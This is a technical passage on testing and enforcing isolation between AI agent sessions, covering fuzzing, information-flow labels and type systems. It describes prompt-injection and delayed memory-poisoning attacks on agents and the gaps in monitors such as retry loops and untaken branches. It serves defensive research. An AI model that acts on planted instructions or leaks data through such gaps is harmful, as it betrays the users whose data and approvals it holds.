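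On 10 C and C++ programs with known leaks, LeakFuzzer found each leak in at least some of its 20 runs of up to 24 hours. An ordinary fuzzer combined with either of two standard error detectors found 3 of the leaks. But LeakFuzzer missed the leak in the database PostgreSQL in 9 of the 20 runs, and the one in a 439-line network driver in 12, because very few inputs trigger it. A day of fuzzing that finds no leak is therefore weak evidence that a program has none.

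*NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) extended the approach to estimate a leak's size. If one public input can lead to n different outputs depending on the secret, a run can reveal log₂ n bits. In the faulty approval store, if B requests 10 commands, it can receive any of 2¹⁰ lists of answers, depending on which commands A has approved. B then learns 10 bits, A's complete record for those commands.

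### Interleavings, late answers and restarts

The tests so far treat each operation as instantaneous. Real harnesses often read a file of approvals, add an entry and write the file back. Suppose A and B each receive an approval at nearly the same time:

1. A's session reads the empty file.
2. B's session reads the empty file.
3. B's session writes a file that contains B's approval of x.
4. A's session writes a file that contains only A's approval of y.

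B's approval is gone, so B's agent has to ask again. Without A, B's action would have been allowed, so this is an isolation failure even if every key is correct. A test that completes one `approve` before starting the next can't find it.

The generator can find the lost approval if the test splits `approve` into a read and a write and lets the generator choose which context takes the next step. Two contexts with one read and one write each can interleave in six ways, and B loses its approval in two of them. With three steps each there are 20 interleavings, and with ten steps each there are 184,756, so exhaustive checking suits only short cases.

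The test should control this order instead of leaving it to real threads. When outputs differ, LeakFuzzer reruns the input 100 times and discards it if the results are inconsistent. This filters out harmless randomness, but it would also discard a race that only occasionally loses B's approval. If the order is part of the generated input, the failure happens every time and Hypothesis can shrink the input.

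A person may answer an approval request minutes after it appears, so the test can replace `run` with `request(c, x)`, which opens a prompt, and a separate `answer(prompt, yes)`. If the harness remembers only one current request, the generator should soon find the sequence `request(B, x)`, `request(A, y)`, followed by a "yes" to B's prompt. The harness then approves y for A, and B gets nothing. The comparison run also omits answers to A's prompts, because they count as A's activity.

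Restarts need to be a separate operation so that the generator can also find faults in how the harness looks up saved approvals. Both runs keep the restart unless A can cause one by crashing the harness. In that case, the restart counts as one of A's operations and has to be deleted with the others for the comparison.

### Why a live model is a poor test partner

In these tests the generator takes the place of the language model and chooses the tool calls. Using a real model instead would turn an exact comparison into a statistical one. Suppose B's agent requests a certain command in 50% of runs without A and 51% with A. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs this many runs in each group:

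(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

Examining one effect in one scenario this way takes nearly 80,000 runs. With scripted replies and a controlled harness, one pair of runs is enough to determine whether A's activity changed anything in that scenario.

A live model also interferes with shrinking. When the library removes an operation and the failure disappears, it can't determine whether the operation mattered or the model replied differently. Live runs are still useful for learning how often a known leak would matter in practice.

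### Property-based tests written by AI

Writing good properties and generators takes skill, and several studies have used language models to do it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent 100 Python packages and asked it to work out properties from the code and documentation, test them and report bugs. It produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50, sampled from the top-scoring 80%, and judged 56% of them valid. At that rate, each valid bug cost about $10 to find.

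One of those bugs closely resembles the faulty approval store. A function in an Amazon Web Services tool was supposed to give different inputs different hashes, but it gave every list the same one. An approval store or cache that used such hashes as keys would mix up its entries.

Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent, with newer models, on ten larger programs, including PostgreSQL, two compilers and two engines that serve language models. They filed 180 bug reports, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of them as new bugs. Seventy-eight percent of the tests checked properties stated in the documentation. The researchers also found that a documented property can be hard to test when the program doesn't expose the relevant behaviour. A harness avoids that difficulty if it gives its tests access to prompts and saved approvals.

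Because these agents rely on documentation, they need a written isolation policy. Maaz and colleagues report that their agent couldn't distinguish deliberate design choices from bugs. Without a policy, an agent might report a deliberately shared approval as a leak.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang et al., 2026) measures how many bugs such tests miss. It contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and designed so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. When told to write property-based tests, eight models released between November 2025 and April 2026 found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. About a quarter of the bugs involve rules that span several calls, as isolation does. However, the benchmark excludes anything that depends on files, network connections or clocks, so it provides little evidence about races and restarts.

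None of these three studies tested isolation between agent contexts. Property-based testing still seems well suited to the code that coordinates agents' work, which was the least-tested part of the harnesses Xiong and colleagues examined. They attribute the gaps in testing there to inputs that are implicit, changeable and hard to enumerate. A generator can produce far more combinations of these inputs than a developer would write, provided it follows the harness's rules about the order of calls.

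### What passing means

If each test independently fails with probability p, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. After 100 tests with no failures, the bound is about 3%.

The rate refers to sequences *from that generator*. Consider a store that builds its key by joining the context's name and the command into one string:

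```python
joined_key = lambda context, command: context + command
```

If the generator names its contexts A and B, two contexts can never produce the same key, so the test passes however many times it runs. But suppose the real contexts include `user1` and `user12`. If `user1` approves the meaningless command `2rm notes.txt`, joining the name and command gives the key `user12rm notes.txt`. `user12` running `rm notes.txt` has the same key, so `user12`'s agent can delete the file without asking. An attacker who has read the code can cause this collision on the first attempt, although the generator can never produce it.

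Generating awkward context names, such as names that begin with other names, would expose this fault, but another fault may need a different kind of input. A useful test report therefore describes the generator along with the result, including which contexts, names and operations it could produce, how long the sequences were, and how many gave A a real chance to affect B.

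## Tracking information-flow labels while the agent runs

A run-time monitor is code inside the harness that tracks labels on real data and blocks forbidden flows as they happen, so it doesn't depend on a test generator. It would have caught the collision between `user1` and `user12` on the first attempt, because the saved approval would have carried the label {user1} while the request came from `user12`.

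The monitor has three jobs:

1. It labels data on entry. Text that Ana types gets {Ana}, and a web page gets *untrusted*.
2. It combines labels whenever the harness combines data. A prompt gets the combined label of everything in it, and the model's reply gets the same label as the prompt.
3. It checks the label before a tool call, a memory write or a message to another context, and stops the data if the destination's label doesn't allow it.

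Saved data has to keep its label. Otherwise, the agent would load a note saved in Ana's session a week later with no sign that it was hers.

The limit Pandey and colleagues proved for single-run monitors doesn't apply to label tracking, because label tracking allows false alarms. It keeps A's text out of B's prompt even when the text wouldn't have changed what B's agent did.

The checks also have to run outside the model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) attacked a defence made of prompt instructions, including a rule to ask for consent before sharing anything. Their attacks didn't look like requests for information, so the model never applied the rule and disclosed between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items. Their own system, FlowSeal, labels each record with its owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data, however the model interprets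 the task. Leakage stayed at or below 3.3% across their tests. FlowSeal still uses a separate model to compare the outgoing text with the protected records, and that comparison can be wrong.

### The approval store with labels

In a labelled version of the example store, each saved approval has a label listing the contexts that have approved it. The store returns "allow" only if that label fits the context making the request.

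```python
class LabelledStore:
    def __init__(self, key):
        self.key = key
        self.labels = {}              # saved approval -> its label

    def approve(self, context, command):
        k = self.key(context, command)
        self.labels[k] = self.labels.get(k, set()) | {context}

    def run(self, context, command):
        label = self.labels.get(self.key(context, command))
        permitted = label is not None and label <= {context}
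        return "allow" if permitted else "ask"
```

With the faulty key, which is the command alone, two short sequences give these results:

| Operations | Label on the approval of x | B's answer | B's answer without A's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| `approve(A, x)`, `run(B, x)` | {A} | ask | ask |
| `approve(B, x)`, `approve(A, x)`, `run(B, x)` | {A, B} | ask | allow |

In the first sequence, the monitor works. The lookup finds A's approval, but {A} doesn't fit B's context, so B has to ask.

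In the second, A's approval changes the label on a record that B also needs, so B loses an approval that a person had given it. No command runs without permission, so the fault is no longer dangerous, but A still affects B and noninterference still fails. Repairing the key fixes this by giving each context its own record. The labels then block nothing unless a later change breaks the key again.

The store's response to a blocked flow can also leak information. If `run` raised an error in the first sequence, B would see an error when A had approved x and "ask" when A hadn't, so B could tell whether A had approved x. Returning "ask" in both cases avoids this.

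Spawning needs an explicit exception. When parent P starts child A, a copy of P's approval would keep the label {P}, and the store would reject it for A. The spawn code must therefore relabel each copy as {A}. This is the deliberate relabelling that the policy permits, and it happens in one place that a reviewer can find.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a fuller version of this idea that Microsoft researchers built for agents. FIDES labels messages, tool calls, individual arguments, results and stored variables. Each label has an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can list the people allowed to read the data. Reader lists combine by intersection, so if Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

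FIDES applies two main rules before tool calls. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, can go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the call. A tool that sends data out can run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

FIDES also hides data from the main model. If a tool's result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model can ask another tool to send the contents of `#read_emails_0` to the user without reading the emails itself. When a task requires interpreting the text, a second model with no tools reads it and puts its answer in another variable.

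The guarantee is called explicit secrecy, and it is weaker than noninterference. Take the sequence of tool calls that the agent made and apply it to two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets. The public results must be the same. If g is the combined effect of those calls, the condition is

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where =_L means that all the public parts are equal. The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it ignores secrets that change *which* calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues chose it deliberately. In their view, full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

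Because of that omission, explicit secrecy permits the flow in the original faulty store, where A's approval changes only which step B takes next.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some versions of which contain planted hostile instructions. With the model GPT-4o and no attack, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

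| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The ordinary agent completed about half as many tasks with label checks as without them. Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, raised the completion rate by about 8 percentage points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the variables better. The rules make some tasks impossible, such as banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

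Without checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against any of the designs with checks on. This is good evidence that the enforcement works. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted every field that one of the benchmark's attacks used, and a company deploying an agent doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

FIDES became an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so a missing label lets data through. The released version has three confidentiality levels (public, private and user identity), none of which names a user. Ana's private notes and Ben's would have the same label, so these levels alone can't keep the two contexts apart. A harness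 that serves both users needs labels that list who may read the data, which Microsoft also describes.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, relies more heavily on separating two models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any tool output. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Hostile text in an email therefore can't change the program, but it can still affect the values the program handles. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that FIDES uses the same pattern to keep untrusted data out of the main model's context.

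CaMeL labels each value with "capabilities", which record where the value came from and who may receive it. Every tool has its own policy over these records. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that such policies can express rules that a simple order of labels can't, but that the guarantee then depends on each policy being written correctly.

CaMeL has no theorem comparable to the one for FIDES. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents the LLMbda calculus, reports that CaMeL's developers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. It also reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

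### Information that passes through a branch

Suppose a program sends B the message "Please wait" only if A has approved x. The text is a constant, so it has no label of its own, but B can learn that A approved x when the message arrives. This is an implicit flow, in which a program passes information through the branch it takes, without copying a value.

Monitors handle this with a program-counter label, which combines the labels of all the conditions the current step depends on. When the program enters a branch that depends on A's approvals, the program-counter label becomes {A}. Everything the program writes or sends inside the branch also gets {A}, so the monitor stops the message to B. CaMeL does this, and it correctly blocks an email when the decision to send it depends on a secret account balance.

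Language models create implicit flows too. Shim and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to clean up a list of real and invented records. If the agent refuses to delete the real records, it reveals which ones are real without writing anything about them.

A program-counter label isn't enough if the monitor tracks only the branch the program takes, a problem known since the 1970s. Suppose a variable starts as "no", and the program changes it to "yes" only if A has approved x. If A has approved, the monitor labels the variable {A} when the program assigns it. Otherwise the program assigns nothing and the variable gets no label, even though the "no" still depends on what A did. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL. They constructed a program in which a variable finished the run without a label although its value depended on a secret.

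One remedy is to examine both branches before the program runs and label everything that either branch could change. Another is to stop the program before it changes an unlabelled variable inside a branch that depends on labelled data. But stopping can itself reveal something about the secret, as in CaMeL's second leak.

CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most noninterference guarantees allow one such bit per run. But the retry loop is outside the tracked code and doesn't count the leaked bits, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

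In both cases, information leaked through something the monitor didn't track, an untaken branch in the first and the code around the interpreter in the second. A reviewer of a labelled harness should therefore concentrate on the places where tracked code meets untracked code. These are likely to include retry loops, error messages, logs and the code that displays approval requests.

### Labels that outlast a session

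Girrens and Wang designed SPA, published in August 2026, for agents that reuse earlier results. In their example, an agent saves an invoice's details on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. If an attacker supplied the account number, the money goes to the wrong account even if the model never follows a hostile instruction.

SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a short description. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the description and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it. The retrieved account number still has Monday's *untrusted* label, so SPA rejects a plan that passes the number to a payment tool requiring trusted data.

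Checking the plan first also avoids CaMeL's two leaks. SPA checks both branches of every condition under the same program-counter label, and variables created in a branch don't exist outside it. A rejected plan ends the request without a retry. The verdict depends only on the plan and the labels, so secret values can't affect it. This resembles compile-time checking of a small new program for each request. A tool can still fail halfway through because of a secret value, and Girrens and Wang don't prove noninterference for the design.

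A test of reuse used AgentDojo tasks split into sequences of two to five requests. With label checks on, later plans retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available. But the checks reduced task success from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because ordinary work often involves acting on outside data.

With the stored labels, attack success fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because planning before reading any tool output had already stopped nearly all attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used barely tests delayed poisoning of stored data, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the stored labels help.

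#### A "non-interference" proof about single runs

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, study delayed attacks directly. Their test agent is an email assistant with long-term memory. A hostile email leaves an instruction in that memory, and the instruction takes effect in a later session, when the user mentions something sensitive such as taxes or health. One of the defences they test is a labelling policy with four rules:

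1. A session becomes tainted when it reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
3. Anything it saves to memory gets the session's current label.
4. A tainted session can't send anything out.

The theorem titled "Non-interference" in the paper's appendix establishes that an attacker's emails can't cause a successful send in a session that has retrieved tainted memory. The agent wrote the hostile memory after reading the inbox, so rule 3 labels it tainted. Retrieving it taints the later session under rule 1, and rule 4 then blocks the send.

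That reasoning is sound if the labels are complete, but the theorem only restricts what a single run may contain, so it isn't noninterference in the sense that compares two runs. A reviewer could check this restriction from one log by looking for any send that follows a tainted retrieval in the same session.

The policy fails a two-run comparison. When the user asks the assistant to send an email in a later session, rule 4 blocks it if the attacker's message left a memory that the harness retrieves, but the email goes out if the message was harmless and left nothing in memory. The attacker's input has changed what the user's agent can do, much as A's approval took away B's in the labelled store.

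The weaker rule is still useful. The policy reduced the attack's success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro to zero, from between 80% and 100% without defences, depending on the type of memory. Das and colleagues exclude covert channels through tool arguments from the guarantee, as well as agents that get tainted content into an untainted memory. The labels record only trust, so they would not keep Ana's memories out of Ben's sessions.

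### Label creep

Every label-tracking system has to deal with label creep, in which one tainted read restricts everything that follows. Under the Trojan Hippo policy, an assistant that has read the inbox can't reply to any of the messages. With the memory type that worked best for Gemini, the policy lowered average success across seven kinds of task from 99% to 71%. The agent failed completely at two kinds that required it to read the inbox and send a reply.

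Labels also spread between contexts. When parent P reads a report from child A, P's conversation gets the label {P, A}. P's next instruction to child B carries that label, so a policy that separates A from B will block the instruction even if it has nothing to do with A's report. Microsoft lists this among the limitations of its release. Once untrusted text enters a conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it.

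The simplest remedy is for P to write B's instructions in a context that doesn't contain A's report, either before reading the report or in a new conversation. Hidden values, as in FIDES, work when the model can pass data along without reading it. When the model does need to know something, it often needs very little information. Costa and colleagues propose including the type of an answer in its label, so that a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text while blocking free text. A yes-or-no answer can't carry a hostile instruction, although it can still be wrong.

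*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, July 2026; corresponding author at the company Archestra) focuses on what an agent can do after a call is blocked. When APPA refuses a call, it searches for permitted ways forward, such as completing a missing step, removing secrets with an approved tool, or asking an authority to approve the call. This approval applies only to that exact call and leaves the conversation's label unchanged.

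APPA can also move a risky read into a temporary child branch. The branch starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and label, reads the untrusted page, and returns only fields in a format the parent fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level. APPA then discards the branch's conversation. The parent's label can stay unchanged only if the deployer has decided to trust values in that format. A manipulated branch could still return a false severity level.

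Pending approvals don't pass between parent and child in either direction, which is the separation the approval store is meant to provide. But APPA keeps one shared log of completed actions, so if a discarded branch has already sent a payment, a rule against paying twice will stop the parent from sending it again. This flow between contexts is sensible and belongs in the inventory as a permitted one.

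The evaluation covered 6,600 episodes on two benchmarks with three models. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that ran with APPA's full protection. Task success ranged from 64.2% to 91%, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. On corporate tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, task success fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the suggested ways forward, while attack success stayed at zero. Much of the task success therefore depended on these two recovery features.

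The 1,320 episodes reuse 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent tests would be. APPA also did much better than two FIDES configurations, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations themselves, and the FIDES policies lacked several rules that the corporate tasks tested. The team describes its guarantee as authorised and audited release and explicitly doesn't claim general noninterference.

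### What remains to verify

A monitor protects real runs, including ones that no test author imagined. If it blocks a flow from A to B in production, the developer has found either a channel missing from the inventory or a label that is too strict, and can turn the sequence of steps that led to it into a regression test.

But the monitor can also have bugs, and the earlier testing methods apply to it. Trying every sequence of three operations on the labelled store with the faulty key finds the lost approval in 4 of the 512 sequences. A developer can also plant faults like those in Hriţcu and colleagues' machines by removing one label combination or one check, then see whether any test fails.

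Correct tracking code still depends on correct labels. A test can list every tool and fail if one has no label, which guards against the permissive default in Microsoft's release. APPA instead marks data from an unlabelled tool as unknown and refuses a sensitive call that depends on it until an approved procedure has assigned a label. Neither approach catches a wrong label. If a developer marks a shared folder as Ana's when Ben can also write to it, the monitor will treat Ben's text as Ana's and record no violation.

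## Checking isolation at compile time with types

A security type system moves the monitor's checks to compile time. The programmer writes a label into each variable's type, and the compiler rejects any program in which data could flow in a direction that the label ordering forbids. The check covers every branch of the code, including branches that have never run.

### The rules

Dorothy Denning proposed this kind of check in the 1970s. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) turned her method into a type system and proved it sound. In this system, an expression has type τ if every variable it reads has label τ or lower. A command has type τ cmd if every variable it assigns to has label τ or higher.

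In the rules below, the checker has to establish everything above the line before it can conclude what is below. For assignment, the rule is

```
x : τ var      e : τ
--------------------
   x := e : τ cmd
```

where "x : τ var" means that x is a variable with label τ. The checker may treat an expression as having a higher label than its own, so public data can go into a secret variable. It may never treat one as having a lower label, so secret data can't go into a public variable.

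The rule for branching is

```
e : τ      c : τ cmd      c' : τ cmd
------------------------------------
    if e then c else c' : τ cmd
```

The type system handles implicit flows by allowing both branches to write only to variables with label τ or higher, so neither can record anything about the condition in a lower variable. CaMeL's monitor missed a leak through a branch that the program didn't take, but a type checker examines both branches.

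Volpano and colleagues outline an extension in which a procedure's type signature gives a label for each parameter and a lower limit on the labels of the variables its body may write to. The checker examines the body once and then compares each call with the signature, which keeps checking manageable in a large program.

The soundness theorem is a two-run comparison. Take a well-typed program, any label τ, and two starting memories μ and ν. If both runs finish, in memories μ′ and ν′, then

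if μ(v) = ν(v) for every variable v with label ≤ τ, then μ′(v) = ν′(v) for every such v.

A loop shows why this holds. If the loop's condition has label τ or lower, it reads only variables that have the same values in both runs, so its result is the same in both. Otherwise, the body can't write to any variable with label τ or lower, so the number of repetitions doesn't affect those variables. *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System* (Snelting and Wasserrab, 2008) later gave a computer-checked proof for a simple language with loops and no threads.

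The theorem doesn't cover runs that never finish. Volpano and colleagues also identify two language features that would break it. One is a random number generator that can write to public variables, because two runs could then differ by chance. The other is a cast that turns untrusted data into trusted data. A harness has both, since models sample their replies and a person's approval endorses untrusted data as trusted. Treating the model's replies as inputs deals with the randomness, but a reviewer still has to examine every endorsement by hand.

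### Type-checking the approval store

For a single command x, the faulty store comes down to three pieces of code:

```
approve(A, x):   approved_x := 1
approve(B, x):   approved_x := 1
run(B, x):       if approved_x = 1 then answer_B := "allow"
                                   else answer_B := "ask"
```

The first assignment happens only when A acts, so the label of `approved_x` must be at or above {A}. The second happens only when B acts, so the label must also be at or above {B}. The lowest such label is {A, B}. The condition in `run(B, x)` therefore has label {A, B}, but both branches write to `answer_B`, which has label {B}. The branching rule requires {A, B} ⊑ {B}, which is false, so the compiler rejects the program.

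Changing the labels doesn't help. If `approved_x` is labeled {B}, the compiler rejects A's assignment instead. If `answer_B` is labeled {A, B}, the harness can't show the answer in B's context. If each context has its own variable, `run(B, x)` reads only data labeled {B}, and the program passes the check.

The repaired store from the earlier sections doesn't pass, even though it satisfies noninterference. It keeps pairs such as (A, x) and (B, x) in one set, and a simple security type system gives the whole set one label, which again has to be {A, B}. Only the values in the pairs separate the contexts, and the typing rules don't depend on values. To pass, the builder has to give each context its own set. This also prevents the collision between `user1` and `user12` in lookups within B's set, because their keys no longer need a context name.

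No algorithm can decide noninterference for every program, so a sound checker has to reject some safe ones. For example, these rules would reject code that copies A's data into B's variable and overwrites that variable with a constant on the next line.

Type checking also finds the capacity fault without a test that fills the store. Suppose the two sets share a limit of 100 approvals. The code that discards B's oldest approval runs only if the total has reached 100. That total has label {A, B}, but the code changes a set with label {B}, so the compiler rejects the code. The compiler also rejects `spawn`, which copies P's approvals into A's set, until the programmer marks the copy as a deliberate relabelling.

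### Contexts that don't exist yet

The programmer in the example could write the labels A and B into the source code because there were only ever two contexts. A real harness creates contexts while it runs, so the programmer can't write a label for each one in advance.

One solution is a type parameter, which stands for a context that the code doesn't name. In Rust, a per-context store could look like this:

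```rust
use std::{collections::HashSet, marker::PhantomData};

struct Context<C>(PhantomData<C>);
struct Store<C> { approved: HashSet<String>, owner: PhantomData<C> }

impl<C> Store<C> {
    fn approve(&mut self, _who: &Context<C>, command: &str) {
        self.approved.insert(command.to_string());
    }
    fn run(&self, _who: &Context<C>, command: &str) -> &'static str {
        if self.approved.contains(command) { "allow" } else { "ask" }
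    }
}
```

`PhantomData` stores nothing and is there only to let the compiler track C. Passing a `Context<B>` to a `Store<A>` is a compile error. This check is weaker than a security type system because the answer is an ordinary string that A's code could pass to B.

Type checking also fails to keep contexts apart if the harness gives every session the same type. Ana's and Ben's stores would then both be `Store<Session>`, and the compiler would accept code that swapped them. A known remedy is to open each context through a function that creates a new type-level name, valid only inside one block of code. The compiler then treats two contexts as different even if the same line of code created both.

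The harness still has to load the right approvals when a session resumes, using an identifier that arrives at run time. The compiler can't detect a lookup that returns Ana's approvals for Ben's session, because the types only keep approvals separate after they are loaded. The lookup therefore needs testing.

Jif, an extension of Java that began as a 1999 language called JFlow, also lets labels be ordinary run-time values. A record can hold a label `lb` together with data whose type refers to `lb`. The compiler accepts code that uses that data in B's answer only inside a branch where a check has shown that `lb` may flow to B's label. The check happens at run time, but the program doesn't compile if the programmer leaves it out. OpenClaw's original `session_status` fault was a missing check of this kind.

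Testing a label can reveal information too, so Jif gives the label itself a label. In the previous section's labelled approval store, A's approval changed the label on B's record, which took away B's approval. The result of testing that label depends on A, so B's answer can't depend on the result.

The Haskell library LIO does most of its checking at run time, but it relies on Haskell's types to keep untrusted code from reaching files or the network except through LIO. Those types distinguish pure functions, which can only compute a result, from code that can affect the outside world. LIO gives each computation a current label, which rises when the computation reads labelled data, and a clearance, which limits how far the label can rise. If B's clearance is {B}, reading the shared store would raise B's current label to {A, B}, so LIO stops the read. Because a forbidden flow shows up as a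 run-time error, LIO handles new contexts easily, but a builder can't know in advance that the harness is free of such errors.

### Labels in ordinary Rust

Jif needs its own compiler. *Cocoon* (Lamba, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduces a library that works with the ordinary Rust compiler, although it relies on Rust features that aren't yet stable. The library wraps a secret in a type such as `Secret<bool, Label_A>`, and code can open the wrapper only inside a marked block with its own label. The block may read data at or below its label, and its result gets the block's label.

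In one example, Alice's calendar has label {a} and Bob's has label {b}. A block with label {a, b} counts the days when both are free. The count also has label {a, b}, so the program can print it only after a call to `declassify`, which a reviewer can find by searching the code.

Cocoon must also stop code inside a block from leaking a secret through a side effect, such as writing to a file. It allows calls only to functions that the programmer has marked as free of side effects, and it transforms those functions' code so that the compiler checks the marking. It also replaces operators such as `+`, because Rust lets programmers redefine them for their own types.

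The system by Lamba and colleagues has labels only at compile time and supports secrecy but not integrity. They aim for noninterference between runs that finish, but haven't proved it. *Carapace* (2025) builds on the same approach and adds run-time labels and integrity, which makes it a closer fit for a harness that creates contexts as it runs.

Cocoon's ban on side effects is sometimes too strict. In a version of the game Battleship, the function that places a secret ship has to write to the grid it receives, and Cocoon's version does this through an escape hatch called `unchecked_operation`. *Filament* (Ching, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) follows Denning's rules more closely. It gives the current branch a label and forbids only writes to data with a lower label. Rewriting Cocoon's example programs this way removed 12 uses of `declassify` or unchecked operations. Filament also works with stable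 Rust, and can pass labelled values through unlabelled library functions while keeping a label on the result.

### Checking code that an agent writes

Jif, Cocoon and Filament check code that people write in advance. Some agents write a short program for each step instead of making separate tool calls, and a compiler can check that program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT that does this. The agent submits Scala 3 code, and TACIT runs the code only if it compiles.

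TACIT relies on capture checking, an experimental Scala feature that tracks capabilities. A capability here is a value, such as a file handle, that lets code do something. (CaMeL uses the same word for its labels on data.) A function's type lists the capabilities the function holds. For example, a function that takes a string and writes it to file `f` has type `String ->{f} Unit`. A function of type `String -> Int` holds no capabilities and is therefore pure.

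TACIT returns the contents of protected files in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method:

```scala
secret.map(s => s.length)                  // accepted
secret.map { s => f.write(s); s.length }   // rejected: it uses f
```

The argument for noninterference has three steps:

1. Code can affect the outside world only through capabilities.
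2. The function given to `map` has none, so it can't send the secret anywhere.
3. Its result goes back into a `Classified` wrapper, so the agent can't read that either.

If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`, whatever the secret is. When the task requires understanding the contents, a separate trusted model reads them and returns a wrapped answer.

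This works only if code can't hide a capability from the compiler, so TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked casts, reflection (looking up code by name at run time) and calls to unsafe libraries. Exceptions can still occur, and TACIT turns them into ordinary failure values at run time. The guarantee doesn't cover timing or termination.

Odersky and colleagues write that the absence of capabilities in pure functions "guarantees non-interference". Computer-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but they acknowledge that showing that safe mode provides its stated guarantees would take a further argument. Their claim therefore has weaker support than the theorem of Volpano and colleagues, though it covers a much larger language.

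The main experiment gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. The table shows how often no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Kind of attack | Trials | With `Classified` | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted instructions | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user requests | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Planted instructions | 120 | 100% | 97.5% |
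| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user requests | 11 | 100% | 27.3% |

The planted instructions rarely worked even without the wrapper, so most of the measured benefit comes from only 11 malicious requests per model. The compiler's rejections are better evidence than these percentages because they don't depend on how the model behaves.

On AgentDojo, one of 1,926 attacks counted as successful. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews containing the attacker's recommendation, which the policy allowed. Odersky and colleagues say TACIT completes tasks at a rate comparable to CaMeL's, but the results vary widely. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

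Writing typed code didn't otherwise make agents much worse at their tasks. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software-repair tasks, the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the τ²-bench programs needed a retry after a compiler error.

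### LACUNA

LACUNA (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a related system also from EPFL, puts the model's code inside a larger program. A programmer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type T. When execution reaches that point, the model writes the code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if a person had written it there.

LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the program needs a number, the compiler rejects the code before the subtraction runs. In Python, the balance would already have changed by the time the error appeared.

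The agent's code can use only the names in scope where the agent is called, so those names determine its permissions. By default, a nested agent call can use everything its parent could, along with any values the parent has created since. To give a subagent fewer permissions, the programmer puts the call in a separate top-level function and passes in only what the subagent needs. The subagent then can't use the parent's local values and capabilities. It can still use top-level definitions, so parent and subagent would share an approval store defined there.

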